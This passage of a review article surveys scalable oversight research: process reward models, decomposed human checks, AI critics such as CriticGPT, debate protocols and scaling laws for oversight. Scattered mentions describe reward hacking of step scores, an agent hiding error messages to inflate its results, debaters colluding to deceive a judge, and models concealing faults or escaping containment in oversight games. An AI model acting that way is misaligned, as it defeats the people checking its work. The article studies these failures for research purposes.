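Process reward models have other weaknesses. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing models typically fail on problems harder than those in two standard collections, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a system trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit quirks in the scoring without reasoning any better.

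Developers can also use the scores to repair a solution. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026), a reward model scores the solution after each step, and the system rewrites everything from the lowest-scoring step onwards. This is much like an automatic version of the click on a mask. But the lowest-scoring step is only the one that looks weakest in that solution, and it may be correct if the solution is sound.

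### A tree of small decisions

People can also divide a judgement before the work begins. Zhou and colleagues took their structured choices for website requirements from a tree of topics. The system draws up this tree in response to a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The tree has five main branches, from an overview of the product to the user's experience of it.

At each end point of the tree, the user answers a few questions by selecting or ranking options, and she can also say she doesn't care or doesn't know. The system summarises her answers, adds them to a running record of her preferences, and revises the rest of the tree to fit, so her early choices affect which questions she sees later. When no topics remain, a model writes the requirements document from the record.

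| Share of intended requirements met | No questions (coding tool) | Free conversation | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The 54% improvement in the paper's abstract is Gemini's relative gain over free conversation, which did worse than asking no questions. For Claude, the tree scored only about two points higher than a tool that asked no questions. Gemini's gain is also smaller when measured by a plain average of the scores for the five branches, which rises from 40% to 53%.

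These results come from 37 cases with the simulated user, which had the full list of intended requirements. In a separate check, its choices matched people's 68% of the time, and people matched each other 72% of the time. The simulator may therefore be a fair substitute for people who know what they want, but the test provides little evidence about real customers who haven't decided yet.

One hired non-expert also worked through ten cases, and the documents improved as they answered more questions. In a case about monitoring website speed, the system asked how sensitive the alerts should be, how to define "slow" and which regions to cover. The user chose "recommended" for the first two. Choosing "recommended" takes almost no effort, but it leaves the decision to the model. The finished document left out a programming interface and a command-line tool, both of which were intended requirements.

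Zhou and colleagues then trained the system to ask questions that drew fewer "don't care" answers. This raised the share of requirements met from 52.7% to 53.6%, although the score for business rules fell. A system could also get fewer such answers by avoiding dull but necessary topics. Even good questions establish only what the user wants, so someone still has to check whether the code does it.

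### Ruling out wrong answers

Some questions need more expertise than any one person has. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the illness isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from judgements like this.

Each question has K possible answers, with one specialist for each. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the right answer is the one in her field. If she says yes, they have the right answer. If she says no, they have ruled out one wrong answer, which is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong answers because they picked her at random.

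Let A be the model's accuracy. When the model is right, it can't have chosen the excluded answer. When it is wrong, which happens in a share 1 − A of cases, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that the specialist excluded that one is 1/(K − 1). The share s of cases in which the model chose the excluded answer is therefore, on average,

s = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Rearranging gives the estimate:

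A = 1 − (K − 1)s

With four options, a model that chose the excluded answer in 10% of cases has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%, and a person can calculate this without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the excluded answer isn't chosen at random. The table uses a model whose true accuracy is 70% on questions with four options.

| Which wrong answer people exclude | Share in which the model chose it | Estimated accuracy |
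|---|---|---|
| One of the three at random | 10% | 70% |
| Always one that the model would never choose | 0% | 100% |
| Whenever the model is wrong, the one it chose | 30% | 10% |

If annotators could pick which answer to rule out, they might well pick an absurd one, and the model would look better than it is. Choosing the specialist at random prevents this, provided that the specialists answer correctly. If they ruled out the right answer 2% of the time, and these mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 66%.

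Exclusions also contain less information than right answers, so the estimate varies more from sample to sample. With n exclusions its variance is

(A + K − 2)(1 − A) / n

compared with A(1 − A)/n for right answers. In the example, 1,000 exclusions give a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, and 1,000 right answers give 1.4. To match the precision of right answers, a developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions. That is about 3.9 times as many here, but 71 times as many for a model with 20% accuracy on questions with 16 options.

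Yin and colleagues had a model sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, then estimated its accuracy in two ways. A small set of labels giving the correct industry produced an estimate of 19.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. A set 15 times as large, with labels that only ruled out an industry, produced an estimate of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points. On medical abstracts, which have fewer categories, the correct labels gave an estimate of 70.4% and the exclusions gave 68.8%. Combining the two was more precise than using either alone.

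No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the exclusions from answer keys, so they tested the statistics but not how reliably a cardiologist rules out heart disease. They also used exclusions to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining calls to a language model. The combinations it found beat seven hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, but the researchers reported the better of two scoring methods each time and didn't measure how much better a search guided by correct answers would have done.

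An accuracy estimate also doesn't show which answers to fix. If a model makes 300 mistakes on 1,000 four-option questions, ruling out one wrong option per question will expose about 100 of them.

### Errors that appear only in the whole

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. Wu and colleagues' model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal, and a labeller who saw only the same passage might well have approved. A book's summary can also leave out a main theme when the evidence for it is spread across small details. A growing resentment, for example, may show in a dozen remarks, none of them important enough for a chapter summary.

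Checking a program's components separately can miss a bug caused by how they interact. Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers could narrow down the source of a bug by each ruling out their own component. But if one component outputs distances in metres and another reads them as feet, every engineer may truthfully say that her component works as designed.

One reply is to divide the task better, for example by asking directly whether two components use the same units. This works for a conflict somebody has thought of, but checking every pair of passages takes a lot of work, since 200 passages make 19,900 pairs. Wu and colleagues think a model could learn to divide books more sensibly than their fixed program did, though they doubt this would recover a theme scattered across many chapters.

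Christiano and colleagues reply that the division needn't be perfect. If a person with several copies of the learner does even slightly better than one copy alone, the learner can improve in the next round. Each copy can also build on the answers of earlier ones. They point out that organisations often outperform individuals, although employees share years of background that someone answering an isolated subquestion lacks.

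The trained learner may also find a way to treat the problem as a whole, because the subquestions serve only to produce its training data. But if no subquestion exposes the confusion between metres and feet, the training answers will contain the mistake too. Much therefore depends on whether the most dangerous errors show up in a part, or in a comparison a person would think to make. The toy tasks can't settle this, because the researchers chose tasks they already knew how to divide.

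### Mistakes that accumulate

Wu and colleagues asked labellers to judge each higher-level summary only against the summaries it was based on. If the summary of one passage wrongly says that the butler inherits the house, every summary above it can repeat the mistake and still get full marks. Summaries of whole books were in fact rated much lower than any of the individual steps.

Small error rates add up when each answer depends on two answers from the level below. If 99% of the answers at the lowest level are right, about 98% are right one level up and only about 72% are right five levels up. This assumes that errors are independent, that one wrong subanswer makes the answer above it wrong, and that nobody catches the errors.

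People can catch some errors in the subanswers. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm that stood in for the human returned a question mark instead of a guess when the subanswers contradicted each other. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests using several agents for the same job, or training agents to look for each other's mistakes, but leaves open whether this would keep errors from growing.

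For books, Wu and colleagues suggest letting labellers consult the original text when a summary looks confusing. They didn't do this themselves because GPT-3 could read so little text at once and because it would have made the labellers' task harder. A reader who doubts a claim can also trace it down the tree of summaries to the passage it came from, but a fluent summary may give her no reason to doubt it.

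Zhou and colleagues warn that an early misunderstanding of what the user wants can shape all the later questions in the tree of decisions, so the system settles on the wrong goal. They don't intend the method for safety-critical work.

### The labour of many small checks

Dividing a task makes each check shorter, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the total work. Wu and colleagues' labellers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. At that rate, checking all 200 passages of one book would take over 13 hours, about as long as it takes to read and summarise the book.

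People saved time by checking only a sample of the steps. Each step took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a whole book, so the hours that produced 100,000 labels would have covered at most 2,000 whole books. Sampling suits training because the model can apply what it learns from the sampled steps to all the others.

Sampling is much less useful for deciding whether to accept one particular program. If one of its 200 parts has a serious fault, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 10% chance of picking the faulty one, and even then may miss the fault. To do better without reading everything, she needs help choosing where to look.

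## AI critics and debate as aids to human judges

A reviewer who can't read every line of a long program can ask a second AI system, which researchers call a critic, to read it and point out possible faults. If the critic writes "this function crashes if the list is empty", the reviewer can run the function on an empty list to check, instead of searching thousands of lines for a fault that may not exist.

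### From searching to checking

This approach assumes that an alleged error is easier to check than the whole output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built artificial tasks that illustrate this. In one, a model puts a long list of words in alphabetical order, and a critique names two neighbouring words that are in the wrong order. Anyone can check those two words without reading the rest of the list.

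A critic saves time only if enough of its allegations are true. Suppose checking one allegation takes v seconds and a share g of allegations are true. If reviewers judge them all correctly and each true one concerns a different fault, the time per fault found is

v / g

In the hard batch of the earlier cost model, reviewers searching without help found 50 of the 100 faults and spent 12,000 seconds on each. Suppose a critic flags 400 possible faults in the same programs, 60 of them real, and each takes 300 seconds to check. Reviewers who check them all find 60 faults and spend 2,000 seconds per fault. The critic saves time only if more than 2.5% of the faults it flags are real, because at 2.5% reviewers spend 300 / 0.025 = 12,000 seconds per fault, the same as without help.

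The other 40 faults are harder to catch, because reviewers who only check the critic's allegations won't find a fault that the critic didn't mention. A critic also can't report information it doesn't have. If an agent has discarded an error message, a critic that reads the same log as the reviewer has no more information than the reviewer, so the agent still has an incentive for deceptive inflation.

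### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained language models on human-written critiques to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Labellers then looked for as many flaws as they could, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, in some cases after the researchers had asked them to plant a flaw that was hard to detect.

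| | Labeller alone | Labeller with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model's summaries in which labellers found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Labellers took about as long with the critiques as without them. The share of critiques judged valid by the people who wrote the misleading summaries also hardly changed, so the extra ones weren't mostly false alarms that labellers had accepted. Much of the increase came from minor flaws, usually omissions, and labellers with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

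More capable models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but they also wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often. This suggests that critics might keep up with the systems they criticise. The trend was less consistent on the artificial tasks, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to treat it as fundamental.

They also found that a model could rate an answer as flawed without being able to write a critique that identified the flaw. This gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. A critic's failure to name an error therefore doesn't show that the output is sound.

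### Critiques of code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from critiquing summaries to critiquing code, and from imitation to RLHF. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4. Training it required people to judge critiques of code, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know where the bugs are. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

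CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than other contractors who reviewed code without help. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. Contractors who didn't know the source of each critique preferred the model's to the human one more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring ones. McAleese and colleagues thought the human reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

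The models made more false allegations than people did. They invented bugs and complained about trifles, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. A critic that makes more claims will catch more bugs and raise more false alarms, so the researchers added a way to adjust the balance. The system generates 28 candidate critiques of each program and picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

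A higher λ favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which value of λ would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant collecting feedback again at each setting.

When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and kept others unchanged, but seldom added their own. The resulting critiques covered about as many of the serious problems as CriticGPT's did, with fewer false alarms. They covered more than the critiques people wrote alone, but also had more false alarms. The contractors therefore mostly filtered CriticGPT's claims, and they probably missed most of the bugs that it missed.

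CriticGPT also found faults in answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first labeller had rated "flawless". Where it flagged a problem, the researchers asked people to review the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. Without critiques, second labellers gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour because the 24% covers only answers in which it flagged a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted a critique because it sounded right.

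The programs in these tests were short, and the researchers didn't study bugs spread across many lines. They also didn't train a model on the improved labels to see whether it wrote better code. If a critic consistently misses certain kinds of error, it could make labels more accurate on average, but a model trained on those labels could still learn to make those errors.

### An opponent for the critic

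Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems debate a question before a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the weakest claim in the other's case. Developers would train the debaters by having a system debate itself.

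Suppose two debaters are arguing about whether an online shop's program works. One says it does, and the other says it crashes when a customer's basket is empty. The first replies that line 212 handles empty baskets. The second points out that line 208 has already divided by the number of items. The judge can see who is right by reading five lines. He hasn't checked the rest of the program, but if it had a fault that was easier to demonstrate, the second debater would have done better to mention that one.

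Debate needs less human judgement than dividing a task and checking every part. If each claim rests on two smaller claims, and this continues for ten levels, the bottom level has 1,024 claims. In a debate, the opponent picks one claim to dispute at each level, so the judge rules on only one of the 1,024. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also compares how a debate narrows to an easily verified claim with how people divide a difficult task into manageable ones.

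Irving and colleagues describe the advantage using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They assume that the judge can do only an amount of work that grows polynomially with the size of the question, such as n² or n³ for a question of size n. A judge acting alone can settle questions in the class NP, for which a correct answer comes with a proof short enough for the judge to check. A judge of a debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

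In a board game, proving that the first player can force a win generally requires covering every reply the opponent might make, and the list may be far too long to read. But if two perfect players play the game, whoever can force a win will win, and the judge needs to know only the rules to see who won.

This promise depends on several assumptions. The debaters must play optimally, and the judge must get the last small claim right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) identifies another assumption, that lies are easier to refute than the truth when debaters play optimally. The debaters must also remain opponents, since two advanced systems might do better by cooperating to deceive the judge.

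In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a computer program that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. When competing debaters tried to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The experiment supports the idea that competition brings out useful evidence, but it doesn't test whether people can follow an argument.

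### Arguments that nobody can refute

Debates between people on tricky physics questions exposed a weakness in this scheme. A debater defending the wrong answer could build a long, complicated argument, and the honest debater could find no short, simple rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) attributes the discovery to Barnes and Christiano, who called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

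Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater may have good evidence that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false step, and a challenge to a random step has only a one in 1,000 chance of hitting it. The honest debater can tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could make the same claim about an equally long argument that is sound. A judge who accepts every long argument in which nobody can find an error will therefore accept some false ones, while a judge who rejects them all will also reject sound ones.

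Theorists have tried to change the rules of debate so that the honest debater still wins. The original proof assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, an exponential count such as 2⁵⁰ is about a million billion steps, while a polynomial count such as 50² is 2,500. The protocols also cover AI systems whose behaviour is partly random.

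That result makes honest debate feasible, but a hidden flaw can still be hard to locate. Prover–estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, addresses obfuscated arguments more directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says the protocol aims to reduce the risk of arguments that are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate. Both results are about idealised players, and developers would still have to show that training produces debaters who behave like them.

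### Does debate help judges who can see everything?

Early experiments with people used the QuALITY questions about short stories. Debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found an improvement. Its human debaters could quote from the story, which the judges couldn't read. The judges could also ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

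These judges lacked the text they needed, and the debaters' quotations supplied some of it. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate weakens when judges can read the passage themselves, so some of the earlier gains may have come from debaters retrieving evidence. A judge who has the whole program but can't find the bug needs a different kind of help.

Elasky and colleagues tested that harder case, but used only AI models as debaters and judges. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. A developer could use this verdict as a reward label, rewarding the proposer when the judge approves. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

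The problems were 976 programming challenges and 120 visual puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2. The researchers could check the judges' verdicts automatically for both. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 80 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them has 80% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.44, because the judge never identifies a wrong one.

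| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own check, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
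| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the rate at which judges approved incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. This mistake is especially harmful in training because it rewards faulty work. Opus 4.5 instead tended to reject correct solutions when it saw them without any argument. Adding the critic's first statement raised its approval of correct solutions by 33 points, but also raised its approval of incorrect ones by about 8.

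Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions: the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to test the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. The gpt-oss judge usually worked through the problem itself when it heard only from the proposer, but once a critic had spoken, it mostly summarised both sides' arguments. Because they tested only five pairings, the researchers treat these conditions as a hypothesis. The experiment could also have missed gains smaller than 3 to 5 points in the unsuccessful pairings.

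The size of the gain also depended on the setup. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points. When the researchers replaced its judge with the 122B model, the same size as the debaters, the gain fell to 3.3 points. The judge's score with debate hardly changed, but its score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81. A developer with an AI judge could get most of the benefit of debate by using a better judge, which isn't possible when the judge is a person.

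Rebuttals did not measurably help the judge, who did as well after reading the solution and one statement from the critic as after a full debate. This is the newest evidence for the simple critic that Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. studied, and it suggests that developers can skip further rounds. The result covers only verdicts on finished solutions, and rebuttals might still be useful for training debaters.

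In the successful pairings, the judges' scores came within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer who skipped the judge and adopted the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The experiment could have shown the judge's value as an independent check only if the critic were sometimes misleading, and the critic had no incentive to mislead. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train a model on the resulting labels.

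Evidence conflicts on whether models are good critics of code. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one from scratch. In Elasky and colleagues' study, models solved 60–74% of problems and scored 76–91% when judging solutions. But a judge choosing between "right" and "wrong" can often succeed by guessing, so those figures don't show that the models found the faults.

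### When the overseen system is much stronger

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in capability grows. They had language models play both sides of four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it, so these results aren't about human judges either.

They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used for chess. If the overseer has a rating of E_o in a game and the system it oversees has a rating of E_s, the overseer's chance of winning is

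p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_s − E_o)/400))

If the two sides have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the overseen system is rated 400 points higher, the overseer wins about 9% of the time. Each model received one rating as overseer and another as the overseen system. The researchers compared these with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, a measure of its general ability. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when further ability no longer helped.

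They used the fitted lines to estimate the success of nested oversight. In this scheme, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The table gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
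| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly an opponent | 13.5% |
| Code audit | Notice a concealed fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Keep an AI system contained in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate shows almost no ability to oversee a system 400 points stronger, because it is close to the 50% a judge would get right by tossing a coin. It is far higher than the estimates for the other games, but random players almost never win those games.

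Success falls with a larger gap because general ability usually makes the overseen system better at the game, while the first overseer stays the same. Adding steps makes each contest more even, but every step has to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 points of general ability add 50 rating points in either role, and that the rules give the overseer a 300-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. For a gap of Δ and n equal steps, the chance of success is

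[1 / (1 + 10^((0.5Δ/n − 300)/400))]ⁿ

| Number of steps | Gap of 400 | Gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 24% |
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 32% |

One step is best with the smaller gap. A second step helps with the larger one, but the best available chance of success is still only 33%. If the rules gave the overseer no advantage, one step would always be best and the chance would be even lower.

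In the debate game, stronger debaters were no harder to judge, and stronger judges did better. Engels and colleagues find this promising, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions didn't get harder as the judges improved. A stronger judge may simply have known more of the answers. In the code game, general ability helped the concealing side more than the auditing side, because weaker models often failed to produce a fault that met the game's conditions. Among the faults that did, those made by stronger models were no harder to spot.

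These estimates are better for comparing designs than for predicting real failures. The models had been told to deceive, and in the wargame another model decided who had won. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a flaw that one overseer misses could affect every later step.

### Judges who have already seen the AI's answer

Another difficulty is that people often know the AI's answer before they start to judge. Recchia and colleagues studied confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and its answers were right 75% of the time.

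In the first experiment, half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it, which is close to a one-turn debate. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who went straight to the conversation, but the main analysis found no significant benefit. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments did help when the model's own answer was wrong. Oversight matters most in these cases, but the result needs a separate test.

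For the second experiment, which gave people better conditions, the researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and argument from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes checking them on the web. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of questions they could research to check its answer.

| | Accuracy |
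|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and its list of questions | 73% |
| People with neither (10 people) | 73% |

The list of questions didn't help, perhaps because only about 40% of them, in experts' judgment, would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The rest took up time, as a critic's false alarms do. Two of the ten people who worked without AI help scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had it. With so few people, these scores may reflect their skill more than the lack of AI.

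After their research, people who had read GPT-4's answer were more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong. This was true even of a later group who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirming any part of the answer made people more confident in all of it. Similarly, a reviewer might check three true statements in a summary and then trust the fourth without checking it.

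Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The questions were hard, and people without AI help also got 27% of them wrong, so some searches probably turned up misleading information. Leaning towards a source that is usually right is also reasonable. We can be more confident that, even with 20 minutes of research and a financial incentive, people judged the answers no better than someone who accepted every one.

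Recchia and colleagues would ideally have judges start with an open mind, without knowing which answer the AI favours. Developers could arrange this for a debate over two answers, but a reviewer has to see a program to judge it. The researchers also knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than reading a leading model's answer and its argument for it alone. Elasky and colleagues have since reported an advantage over a similar baseline, but only for AI judges.

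### Use by AI companies

In a review of earlier research, Bodkin and colleagues claim that no leading AI company has documented production use of scalable oversight protocols. They cite no survey of company practice to support this. The companies' own statements broadly fit the claim, though this depends heavily on what counts as a protocol.

The closest thing to an exception is OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT. It reports that people who reviewed code with the critic's help outperformed those without help 60% of the time, and that OpenAI was beginning to integrate similar models into its RLHF labelling to help the people who rate answers. The announcement doesn't show whether OpenAI completed this integration or how well the critics worked in routine use.

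Bodkin and colleagues quote more recent statements that describe AI systems checking AI work with less human involvement. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, says the company is at a stage where automatic reviews are among the main safeguards and people step in only for exceptions. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output. Both companies have published figures on how much of their research AI systems do and how often people intervene. According to Bodkin and colleagues, none of these figures measures whether staff understand the work.

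Companies already use scalable oversight if the term covers any AI review of AI output. Meta documented something similar when it used AI verifiers to check masks for SAM 3's training data, but the verifiers took over a task that people could do themselves. The protocols in the research literature are meant to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, and no company statement discussed here documents routine use of the protocols for that purpose. Companies may be using them without saying so, in which case outsiders can't tell how many errors the critics miss or how many of their false alarms reviewers accept.
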